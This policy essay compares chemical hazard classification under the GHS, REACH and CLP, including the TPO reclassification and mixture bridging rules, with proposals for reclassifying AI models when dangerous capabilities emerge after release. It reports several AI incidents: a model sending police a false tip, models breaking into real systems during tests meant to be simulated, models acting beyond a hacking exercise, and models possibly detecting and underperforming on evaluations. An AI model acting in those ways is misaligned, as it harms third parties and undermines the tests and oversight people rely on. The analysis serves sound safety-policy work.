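In the EU, the REACH regulation requires suppliers to update a chemical's safety data sheet without delay when they learn of a new hazard, and to send the new version to everyone they supplied with the chemical in the previous 12 months. Under the CLP regulation, if a chemical turns out to be more hazardous than its label indicates, the supplier must change the label "without undue delay", which gives inspectors no specific date to enforce. Suppliers must make other label changes within 18 months.

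The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (2024) set a six-month limit for changes that add a hazard class or make a classification more severe. Lawmakers said a definite deadline would be easier to enforce. In November 2025, before the limit took effect, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2439* (2025) postponed it to 1 January 2028, citing the burden and cost to companies.

Lawmakers then weakened it. The European Commission had proposed dropping the fixed limit and going back to "without undue delay". But the negotiators who reached a deal in June 2026 chose a limit of 15 months, partly because of possible public health concerns, according to the European Parliament's *Chemicals*. Parliament gave its final approval on 22 October, Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026) reported, and the member states' governments followed in November. The law also delays the start again, to 1 January 2030, according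 to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). It is due to appear in the EU's Official Journal before the end of 2026.

| Change | United States | EU at present | EU from January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sheet, new hazard information | 3 months | Without delay | Without delay |
| Label, more severe hazard | 6 months | Without undue delay | Without undue delay, 15 months at most |
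| Label, other changes | 6 months | 18 months | 18 months |

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) defends the longer limit on practical grounds. Small companies often pay outside printers to make their labels, and the fold-out labels that fit several languages on a small bottle take much longer to produce. These difficulties are real, but American suppliers already have to update their labels within six months. The proposal would give EU suppliers 15 months to label a newly discovered danger, only three months less than they get for less urgent changes, such as when a chemical proves less hazardous than thought.

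When the period begins may matter as much as how long it lasts. Under the 2024 text, it begins when a supplier obtains the results of a new evaluation of the chemical or receives them from someone else. A manufacturer who is slow to evaluate a published study therefore postpones the deadline, although CLP requires companies to keep up with new science and evaluate it without undue delay. Each company further down the supply chain gets its own period. If a solvent maker, a paint maker and a distributor who relabels the paint each took the full 15 months before passing the news on, the last label would change almost four years after the first evaluation. The European Union asks suppliers to cooperate to prevent this, but doesn't set a limit for the whole chain.

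### How the EU makes a classification binding

For the most serious hazards, the EU keeps a list of harmonised classifications that are legally binding on everyone who sells a listed substance, rather than relying on each supplier's judgement. The list has mainly covered substances that cause cancer, genetic mutations, reproductive harm or breathing allergies. The 2024 revision extends it to further hazards, including hormone disruption.

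A national authority usually starts the process by telling the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) that it intends to propose a classification. Companies can make proposals too, and since the 2024 revision the Commission can ask ECHA or the European Food Safety Authority to prepare one. ECHA publishes the intention so that manufacturers and critics have time to gather evidence. The proposer then submits a report on the relevant studies, and ECHA opens it to public consultation.

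The Committee for Risk Assessment, a group of scientists nominated by the member states, has 18 months from receiving the proposal to adopt an opinion. Its members examine the substance's hazard but not the economic cost of classifying it. The opinion takes legal effect only when the Commission amends an annex to CLP, usually for many substances at once. The new classification normally becomes compulsory 18 months after the amendment enters into force.

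The revision is meant to speed up the middle of this process. The Commission should now adopt the amendment without undue delay, preferably before the end of the calendar year after the committee's opinion appears. Authorities can also propose one classification for a group of similar substances if there are good scientific reasons to expect them to behave alike. This avoids repeating tests and procedures for substances similar to one that experts have already assessed.

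Harmonised classification makes updating harder. Once a substance is on the list, suppliers must use the listed category for the hazards that the entry covers, though they remain responsible for classifying any others. A supplier with new evidence that a listed substance belongs in a worse category must therefore take a proposal to a national authority, which may refuse it, and then wait for the law to change before printing a stronger warning.

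### TPO, from suspicion to ban

TPO is a photoinitiator, a substance that makes a liquid gel harden under a lamp. Nail salons used gels containing it, and manufacturers put it in inks and coatings. It was already on the EU's list in Category 2 for reproductive toxicity, meaning authorities suspected it of damaging fertility. After a 2014 opinion from the EU's scientific committee on consumer safety, cosmetics law allowed up to 5% TPO in artificial nail products for professional use, according to CosmeticOBS's *TPO added to Candidate List*.

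The Swedish authorities thought that Category 2 was not strict enough. They planned to use a procedure called substance evaluation to request new studies on whether TPO belonged in Category 1B, which is for substances presumed to harm human reproduction. They did not need to, because ECHA checked the data that companies had submitted under REACH and requested two reproductive studies itself. One followed exposed animals and their young, the other tested for harm before birth, and the results confirmed the concern.

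Sweden submitted its proposal on 30 June 2020. According to the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *CLH report for diphenyl(2,4,6-trimethylbenzoyl)phosphine oxide* (2020), which uses TPO's full chemical name, the first draft came from IGM Resins, a photoinitiator supplier. The company was arguing for a stricter classification of something it sells. CLP requires manufacturers and importers to submit a proposal when they have new information that may change a harmonised classification, and the rule seems to have worked in this case.

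The scientific stage went fairly quickly. ECHA's *RMOA Conclusion Document* records that in September 2021, after public consultation, the Committee for Risk Assessment agreed with Sweden and moved TPO to Category 1B. The committee also classified TPO as a cause of allergic skin reactions. It reached its opinion by consensus, a little over 14 months after receiving the proposal.

Turning the opinion into law took far longer. ECHA at one stage expected the Commission to publish the new classification before the summer of 2023, but the Commission did not adopt it until that October. The Official Journal published it on 5 January 2024, and it became compulsory on 1 September 2025. The whole process took five years and two months, including nearly four years after the scientists had agreed.

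If the 2024 timetable had been in force, the Commission would have aimed to adopt the classification by the end of 2022, about ten months earlier than it did. Meeting that target would still have left most of the delay.

The delay mattered more because the new classification led to a ban on TPO in cosmetics as well as changing the warning on its containers from "suspected of damaging fertility" to "may damage fertility". EU cosmetics law prohibits Category 1B ingredients unless they qualify for an exemption, and Personal Care Insights (2023) had reported as early as February 2023 that TPO would be prohibited. The ban and the new classification both took effect on 1 September 2025.

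Manufacturers need time to find another photoinitiator and test new gels, but much less time to print a different warning. The EU tied the warning and the ban to a single date, so people who handled TPO had to wait for information because companies needed time to reformulate. It would be better to require the warning soon after the committee's opinion and impose the ban later. Data sheets helped a little in the meantime, since suppliers had to add new hazard information to them without delay. But nail technicians probably read data sheets less often than factory safety officers do.

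The law that Parliament and the Council approved in late 2026 partly separates the dates by delaying the end of sales, but it does not bring the warning forward. When a reclassified ingredient becomes illegal in cosmetics and no company has asked for an exemption, companies will have six months to stop placing new products on the market and 12 months to end sales. The current rules have no staggered transition. If a company asks for an exemption, the phase-out starts only after a decision. A refusal on safety grounds then gives the company three months to stop placing new products on the market and nine months to end sales. If the refusal is because a suitable alternative exists, the company has 24 months to stop placing new products on the market and 36 months to end sales. The much shorter periods for unsafe ingredients are sensible.

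### How accurate are safety data sheets?

A deadline only helps if suppliers meet it and get the new information right. *Assessment of the Accuracy of Material Safety Data Sheets* (Kolp, Williams and Burtan, 1995) checked 150 American data sheets against reference sources. Of these, 37% described the health effects accurately and 47% listed the correct exposure limits. First-aid information was accurate most often, at 76%. Only 11% of the sheets were accurate in all the areas checked.

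These sheets predate the GHS, which has since standardised the format and the criteria. In a recent enforcement project coordinated by ECHA, European inspectors examined more than 2,500 data sheets in 28 countries and judged about 35% of them non-compliant, which is a better result but still not a good one. Some suppliers had failed to update their sheets and were still using an old format after the deadline for replacing it.

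The two figures are not directly comparable. Kolp and colleagues checked the content against independent references, while the inspectors checked compliance with EU law, and a sheet can have the right headings but contain the wrong toxicity data. Neither group measured how long suppliers take to act on a new study. Still, if a third of data sheets fail an inspection that companies know may come, it seems unlikely that suppliers reliably pick up new toxicity findings that no inspector has pointed out to them.

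The 2024 revision of CLP gives ECHA another way to find outdated classifications. Companies already report their own classifications to a public inventory, where suppliers of the same substance may disagree. ECHA can now tell a company that its entry looks incomplete, incorrect or obsolete. The inventory will also show when each company last updated its entry and, if its classification is milder than the most severe one on file, the reason for the difference.

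### Nobody has to test

The GHS imposes no duty to test, so all these rules apply only to data that already exist. OSHA's criteria state, "There is no requirement for testing chemicals." A supplier who searches the databases for the periodic review and finds nothing has done everything the GHS calls for.

A supplier who thinks only of sales has a reason not to test. Testing an unclassified substance can't improve its label, but a bad result would require the company to add a warning that may drive customers away. Relying on existing data spares animals and avoids duplicate studies, which were both aims of the GHS. But the duty to update a classification has little effect when nobody studies the substance.

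REACH, which dates from 2007, fills part of this gap with its principle of "no data, no market". It also makes companies identify and manage the risks of their substances, as the Council of the European Union's *Chemicals* explains. Companies must register a substance from one tonne per company per year, and more data are required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. At the lowest level, companies mostly provide basic properties and short-term tests. Expensive studies of reproduction are required at higher levels.

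Under the GHS alone, Sweden's concerns about TPO's Category 2 classification could have remained unresolved indefinitely, because no supplier would have had to run the studies that settled the question. REACH allowed ECHA to demand those studies.

REACH also has gaps. It bases testing requirements on tonnage, which roughly tracks how many people might encounter a substance but is a poor measure of how dangerous it is, so a potent chemical made in small amounts may need few tests or none. Companies register substances but not the mixtures they make from them, and polymers are largely exempt. Companies also commission and submit the studies, and ECHA checks only some of the files in detail. Before ECHA checked the file for TPO, companies legally sold it with a fertility warning that turned out to be too weak.

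## How should an AI model be reclassified when a capability comes to light after release?

A developer should move a model to a higher tier within days of a credible demonstration that it has a dangerous capability, and should need much stronger evidence to move it back down. The GHS trigger, "new and significant" information, suits AI fairly well, but its time limits are too long. A supplier who checks the literature on a solvent every three to five years can assume that the solvent's toxicity hasn't changed in the meantime, whereas users of an AI model keep finding ways to draw more capability out of it.

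### How much more an unchanged model can do

After a model's release, the developer and many other people continue to elicit capabilities from it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviews the techniques available at the time and groups them into five types: giving the model tools such as a web browser, prompting it better, running it inside software that breaks a task into steps (scaffolding), choosing the best of several answers, and generating data for further training. Some change the model's parameters slightly, but most don't change them at all.

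To compare such different techniques, Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation *C* scores 45% on a test, and 60% with a new technique. If reaching 60% without the technique would have taken a model trained with computation *C′*, then

compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Techniques that involved fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

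A fivefold gain could matter a good deal for the EU's tiers. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations falls below that line, but a technique worth a factor of five would make it perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵. The presumption still would not apply, because the Act counts the computation developers used for training, not what users later get out of the model.

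The figures come from a review of published results, not from new experiments, and researchers are more likely to publish techniques that work. The gains also differ from task to task and may not multiply when techniques are combined. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models before release, so a 2026 model probably gains less from them than a 2023 model did.

Recent tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show more clearly what extra computing time does. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI had several models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes). AISI plotted the average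 number of steps completed against the tokens used, so readers can see how far the same model would have got with fewer tokens.

More computing time does not help indefinitely. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether models that stalled lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The difference matters after release because better software might well help with planning. AISI also did not specially optimize its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

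Price also limits elicitation, but a run of 100 million tokens is already cheap. AISI put the cost at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese open-weight models. If a developer tests a model on a small budget before release, many people can therefore afford to elicit more capability than the developer measured.

Sometimes the discovery is a new use for a model that people already have. When the makers of the Firefox browser repair a security flaw, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

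The best evidence would come from testing one frozen model every few months, each time with the best tools then available. This would be inexpensive, and a developer could do it for every model it sells. The tests would need to stay hard, because a model that already scores close to 100% has little room to show improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

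### What developers must do now

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing those risks after release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to comply. Signatories monitor their models on the market and give the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable.

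They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The code's examples include a change in the model's capabilities through new tools or more computing time, a serious incident, and an advance in testing methods that casts doubt on the earlier tests. This requirement is very close to the GHS's rule on "new and significant" information, but it is better in one respect because it also covers news about the tests. The GHS rule covers only information about the chemical or its control measures.

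The deadlines are looser. The company has a "reasonable" time to finish the update, but if it is changing the model itself, it must finish the update before making the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office a new report every six months. It can skip the report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The first exemption is a weak point, because a company that has not looked for new capabilities will probably conclude that nothing has changed.

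The European Commission can also move a model into the upper tier regardless of how much computation went into it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers benchmark results and the number of users, among other criteria. A provider who disagrees can ask for a reassessment, but must wait six months after the decision and give new, objective and detailed reasons. The Act therefore already has a "new information" rule for moving a model down, but it has no fixed deadline for moving one up. Because the Act has only two tiers, there is no higher tier for a model already in the upper one that becomes much more dangerous.

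Company frameworks differ more than their similar vocabulary suggests. Anthropic relies mainly on a schedule. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) notes that the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The October 2024 version of its scaling policy was better suited to capabilities discovered after release, because it required a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, even if the company had not trained a larger model.

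OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers new models and significant changes in how the company offers an existing one, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. Both are OpenAI's own actions, so the framework less clearly covers an outsider's discovery about a model that OpenAI has left alone. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for another assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. That obligation ends when the company retires the model or deploys a more capable one, though people may keep using the older model for months.

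OpenAI publishes new results when it changes a model. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the company was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for AI self-improvement. In August, the company gave paying ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol under the same name, while the July version stayed in use in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding tool. The update has its own card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), which distinguishes the two versions by month. A tier for "GPT-5.6 Sol" would be ambiguous without the month, much as a chemical's classification would be if two different solvents were sold under one name.

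A trigger based on "new and significant" information would improve on all three company frameworks, because it would apply no matter who found the information or whether the developer had changed anything. As with chemicals, information should count as "significant" if it would change the tier or the duties that go with it. Companies should keep scheduled reviews as a backup, since the trigger won't work if nobody looks for new information.

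The consequences of moving a model to a higher tier also matter. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The case for flexibility is weaker when a tester has just shown what the current model can do than when nobody knows what the next one will look like.

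### How evidence surfaces, and how it gets lost

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model on sale since the previous autumn, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for witnesses, and the model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

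The tip went to spam, so the police did not act on it. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the event. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days after the discovery. The police called the delay unacceptable.

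Filling in a web form is hardly a dangerous capability, and the incident would not have changed Haiku's tier, but its timing is relevant to how reporting deadlines are set. Anthropic had a record of the event from the first day, yet nearly 90% of the delay came before anyone at the company noticed it. A deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of the information, as OSHA's does for chemicals, would have covered only the last nine days.

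Searching the logs for past incidents is a large job, and a first search can miss some. In July, Anthropic disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across these in August only because it was gathering material for METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

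Safeguards can fail unnoticed as well. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. After discovering the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though the rating stayed within "low". The models had not changed, but the company had overestimated how well its filters covered them. Chemical suppliers rarely have to make this kind of correction, because a chemical's classification does not depend on its packaging.

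Outside testers often find things sooner, partly because they try different approaches. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with cyber safeguards off and internet access on, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. AISI published this on 4 August, eight weeks after the model's release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 80 days later, on 23 October.

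Even at the rate found in that test, about 21%, a tester could easily miss the problem in a small number of runs. If every run had the same independent chance of going wrong, five runs would show no problem 31% of the time. It would take 13 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an outside opinion depends on access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave much less credit to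 the safeguards or to alignment training. They thought the report's evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker to them than the published evidence did.

A low rating based on a model's limited capability holds only while that capability stays limited. If someone finds a better way to run the same model, the main reason for the rating weakens, and the other reasons were weak to begin with. A developer that justifies a low rating this way should therefore name in advance the capabilities that would invalidate it. Any credible sign of one of those capabilities would then count as significant, with no need to argue about what "significant" means.

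A separate review covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research itself. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026). Readers of the August report waited almost three months for this second opinion and cannot check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it might help competitors. That may be a legitimate reason, and chemical companies protect trade secrets too, but outsiders must rely on METR's judgment.

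Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that there is much to audit yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be, even over the next few months. Her argument applies most strongly to a model's intentions. It is much easier to check whether a model can complete an attack on a test network, so it makes sense to start reclassification with such capabilities.

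### Why a negative result may mean little

Unlike a rat in a toxicity study, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and may behave differently when it does. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reported more signs than before that the model knew when testers were evaluating it. The card for the earlier GPT-6 Astra had already named this awareness as a limitation of OpenAI's alignment tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

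A model that recognizes an evaluation might still do its best, but the possibility that it held back weakens a negative result. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and that the test would reveal it 90% of the time if the model tried. After a negative result, the chance falls to about 4%. If a model with the capability recognized the test and held back half the time, the test would reveal the capability only 45% of the time, and a negative result would leave a 19% chance.

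Positive results do not have this problem. If a model breaks into the test network, it is capable of doing so, whatever it inferred about the situation. AI regulators therefore have a better reason than toxicologists to treat positive and negative results differently, including when they decide how much evidence to require before raising or lowering a tier.

### An invented case

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron on 1 March and runs it only on its own servers. The company has three cyber tiers, and a model reaches Tier 3 if it can complete a 30-step attack on a simulated network without human help. Heron failed in all ten runs before release, so the company placed the bare model in Tier 2. On 1 August, an outside evaluator repeats the test with newer software and ten times the computing budget, and Heron completes the attack in three of ten runs.

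The evaluator should report the result to the developer and the regulator on the same day. If only the developer is told, the company that would lose money from a significant result decides whether it is significant. The evaluator's contract therefore must not let the developer block reports to the regulator, even if it lets the developer redact what the public sees.

The developer should then warn the businesses that build products on Heron and anyone it has allowed to fine-tune the model, because they may have made the same capability available without the developer's filters. If the attack used flaws in real software, the developer should give the details to the makers of that software first. It should tell the public the new tier, the date and the general conditions of the test, but give instructions for repeating the result only to the people who have to check it.

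One result of this kind should be enough to change a model's tier. The GHS allows a single well-conducted positive study to justify classification, and the case for relying on one result is stronger here. A toxicity study can give a false positive if a few more animals than usual happen to fall ill, but a model is very unlikely to complete 30 linked steps by luck. Heron's ten failures in the developer's test do not contradict the result, because that test was weaker. Even with a 10% success rate in that test, Heron would have failed all ten attempts 35% of the time.

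Such a result can be wrong for other reasons. Someone may have left the answer where the model could read it, the test network may have had a shortcut that real networks lack, or a tester may have helped the model unintentionally. A second team can check the logs for all of these and repeat a few runs within days, whereas a new study of reproductive toxicity in rats takes many months. The regulator should therefore raise the tier provisionally while a second team checks the result.

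I would be less confident in a single result from a test whose scores vary a lot by chance, such as a trial of how much a model helps novices with laboratory work. A score just above the threshold might fall below it next time, so the regulator should ask for a repeat before changing the tier.

A workable timetable might look like this:

| Time after the finding | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 day | The evaluator tells the developer and the regulator |
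| 3 days | The developer checks whether its filters block the capability, and restricts access if they do not |
| 7 days | The bare model moves provisionally to Tier 3 |
| 30 days | A second team reports, and the regulator confirms or cancels the move |

These periods are a matter of judgment, but similar ones exist. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies two to 15 days to file an initial report on a serious incident, depending on the harm. American chemical suppliers get six months to revise a label, largely because they must print and attach new ones. Heron's developer can change a web page in an afternoon and a filter in perhaps a few days. A full explanation of the model's behaviour, like the one Anthropic published 80 days after AISI's report, takes longer, and reclassification should not wait for it.

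The move to Tier 3 applies to Heron without its safeguards. The system customers use can stay in a lower tier if its filters already block this kind of attack and someone has tested them against it. Whether or not that system stays in a lower tier, the developer now has to protect the parameters better against theft.

Moving Heron back down should be harder than moving it up. The simplest reason to do it is an error in the original test, and if the second team finds one, the regulator should reverse the decision at once. Failing to repeat the result with weaker software or a smaller budget should not count as a reason. The developer might also retrain the model to remove the skill, but that creates a new version, which needs its own tests, including tests of whether modest further training brings the skill back.

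If the original result was ambiguous, new negative results could justify lowering the tier. They should come from a version of the model without refusals, from testers who used the best elicitation known at the time, and from enough runs. With no successes in ten runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, and it takes 60 runs without a success to bring that limit down to about 5%. This calculation assumes that the model performed as well as it could, so the testers should also report any signs that it detected the test.

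A lack of reported misuse is weak evidence, as is a lack of reported accidents under the GHS. METR (2026) gave it some weight in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report. METR thought the report's own evidence, which relied partly on a small staff survey, did not show that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests since the release and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field both supported it. This was reasonable, since the automation of a whole research field would be hard to overlook. Heron's case is different, because people who misuse a model successfully do not usually report it.

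Finally, a regulator may decide that Tier 3 starts in the wrong place, for example because companies now defend their networks much better. Such a change to the criteria should apply to every model at once. Anthropic's August report lists revisions to two of its capability thresholds since the previous report. Revising thresholds is sensible when testers learn more, but if a company raises one shortly after a model has reached it, few people will believe the timing was a coincidence.

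### A three-year review is too slow

On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. In July, AISI had found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on a set of 70 short hacking tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on the simulated networks. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI puts the average gap in general capability since January 2026 at four months.

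A three-year chemical review cycle spans more than five intervals of seven months, and a five-year cycle spans more than eight. If a capability came to light just after one review, openly available models could match it and then go through several more generations before the next. Other chemical timelines are also long by this measure. EU suppliers will have 15 months to apply a more severe label, which is more than two intervals, and the reclassification of TPO took five years and two months, which is almost nine.

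Heron's developer would have even less time than the full lag, because the lag starts at a closed model's release and the evaluator found the capability five months after Heron's. If Heron was among the best models in March, an open-weight model with similar skills could appear in September or October. The 30-day timetable would leave a few weeks to prepare for that model. A six-monthly report might not mention the capability until after the open model was out.

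The estimates are averages over particular tests, and AISI does not think its figure predicts when open-weight models will catch up with the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The gap could widen again, but it has been narrowing recently and would have to become several times wider before a three-year cycle made sense.

A scheduled review every three months would be a reasonable backstop for models still in use. The developer could rerun only the few tests that came closest to a threshold, using the best current tools, and search the logs for incidents. A new elicitation technique should also prompt a review of other models, because a method that reveals a hidden skill in Heron may do the same in its competitors. The EU now lets authorities classify similar chemicals as a group for much the same reason.

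### What reclassification can do after a download

Heron's developer can switch the model off if it decides the model is too dangerous. It could not do this if it had released the weights, because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can copy it, share it and run it on a private computer with no connection to the developer. AISI concludes that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

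Chemical recalls are also imperfect, because some customers never hear about them and others have already used the product. But once production stops, the stock of a dangerous chemical shrinks as customers use it up, since they cannot easily make more. A model is not used up, and anyone with a single surviving copy can restore the whole supply by duplicating it.

The safeguards inside such a model offer little protection. AISI reports that they barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models, and that people with access to the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks it received.

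Reclassification would still reach some of the companies that control access to an open-weight model. Many users don't have the hardware to run the model themselves, so they use it through hosting companies, which can add filters, check who their customers are or stop offering it. Websites that distribute models can take down the official copy and known derivatives. These steps might deter casual attackers, though determined ones would find another source.

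The greater benefit is to defenders. A hospital that learns in August that freely available software can now carry out a certain kind of attack knows what to fix first, and its suppliers know they can no longer wait weeks to deliver a fix after publishing it. The Firefox result would be useful to browser makers even if every copy of GLM 5.3 stayed in circulation.

Reclassifying a released model can also inform decisions about models that are not yet public. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as a preparation period, when defenders can use the most capable systems before comparable ones become available without safeguards. Reclassifying a closed model quickly would mark the start of that period. It would also warn developers who are about to publish a similarly capable model to test for the newly found capability first, while they can still withhold the weights.

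## How does the GHS classify a mixture that nobody has tested?

A supplier can classify an untested mixture from tests on a similar one or by calculation from its ingredients. For acute toxicity, the calculation is a few lines of arithmetic. It works well for mild products, but in two studies, mostly of pesticides, it underestimated the toxicity of more than 40% of the products that animal tests had classified as toxic.

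Suppliers need such methods because they can't test everything they might sell. A company with ten ingredients can combine them in 1,013 ways without varying the proportions, and every animal test costs money and causes suffering.

The rules below come from the tenth edition of the GHS and probably still apply. The eleventh edition's chapter on acute toxicity, UNECE's *Acute toxicity* (2025), fills the same pages as before. (UNECE is the UN commission that publishes the GHS.)

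### Three methods in a fixed order

If someone has tested the whole mixture, the classifier normally uses those results, even if the ingredients suggest a different category. Without such tests, the classifier looks for a similar tested mixture and checks whether one of six "bridging principles" allows its classification to apply to the untested one. If that fails, the classifier estimates the hazard from information about the ingredients. The general rules provide this last method only for health and environmental hazards. All three methods assume a stable product. If a reaction yields a new product, that product needs a new evaluation.

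For cancer, genetic mutations and reproductive harm, the GHS normally classifies a mixture by its ingredients because, according to the United Nations text, reliable data on complete mixtures will seldom exist. Only conclusive data on the complete mixture can change that classification, and only case by case.

This exception also keeps weak studies from overriding what toxicologists already know about an ingredient. Small studies often miss rare effects, so without the exception a supplier could test the mixture on a few rats, find no cancer, and remove the cancer warning.

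### Bridging from a similar mixture

Bridging requires enough data on both the individual ingredients and the similar mixtures. For acute toxicity, the six principles work as follows:

| Principle | What the classifier may assume | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | A mixture keeps its category when the maker adds a diluent no more toxic than its least toxic ingredient | A maker adds water to a Category 3 degreaser and leaves it in Category 3 |
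| Batching | Batches of one product from one manufacturer are about equally toxic | A test of Monday's batch of wood preservative also covers Friday's |
| Concentration | A Category 1 mixture stays in Category 1 if it contains more of its Category 1 ingredients | A maker doubles the amount of poison in a Category 1 rat bait |
| Interpolation | A mixture with concentrations between those of two tested mixtures in one category belongs in that category too | Weedkillers with 10% and 20% of an active ingredient are both in Category 3, so a 15% version is as well |
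| Substantially similar mixtures | One ingredient can replace the same amount of another from the same category | A paint maker swaps one Category 4 solvent for another |
| Aerosols | A spray is as toxic by mouth and through the skin as the liquid it contains | A company puts a tested insecticide into a spray can |

Three of these principles apply only if the new ingredient (the diluent, the new solvent or the propellant in the spray can) is not expected to change the toxicity of the others. A solvent that helped a poison pass through the skin would fail this condition, even if it was harmless on its own. Batching no longer applies if there is reason to believe that batches differ significantly, perhaps because the maker bought a raw material with new impurities. Sprays also need a separate assessment for inhalation, because people can breathe in the droplets.

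The dilution principle is cautious. If the degreaser has an ATE of 200 mg/kg and the maker mixes it with an equal amount of water, people would have to swallow about twice as much for the same effect. Bridging would keep the diluted product in Category 3, but the GHS also lets the maker calculate a new ATE, which would be 400 mg/kg and would put the product in Category 4.

The rule on substantially similar mixtures is less cautious, because it treats two ingredients as equivalent if they are in the same category. Category 4 covers 300 to 2,000 mg/kg. Suppose a paint is half solvent, at 1,800 mg/kg, and half harmless ingredients, and a test puts the paint at 3,600 mg/kg, in Category 5. The maker then switches to a solvent at 320 mg/kg. The new paint's calculated value would be 640 mg/kg, in Category 4, but the bridging principle would leave it in Category 5. A rule that compared the solvents'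 ATEs would avoid this.

In the US version of the GHS, OSHA requires bridging when the data allow it, but not every bridging principle applies to every hazard. For cancer, mutations and reproductive harm, suppliers can use only dilution, batching and substantial similarity.

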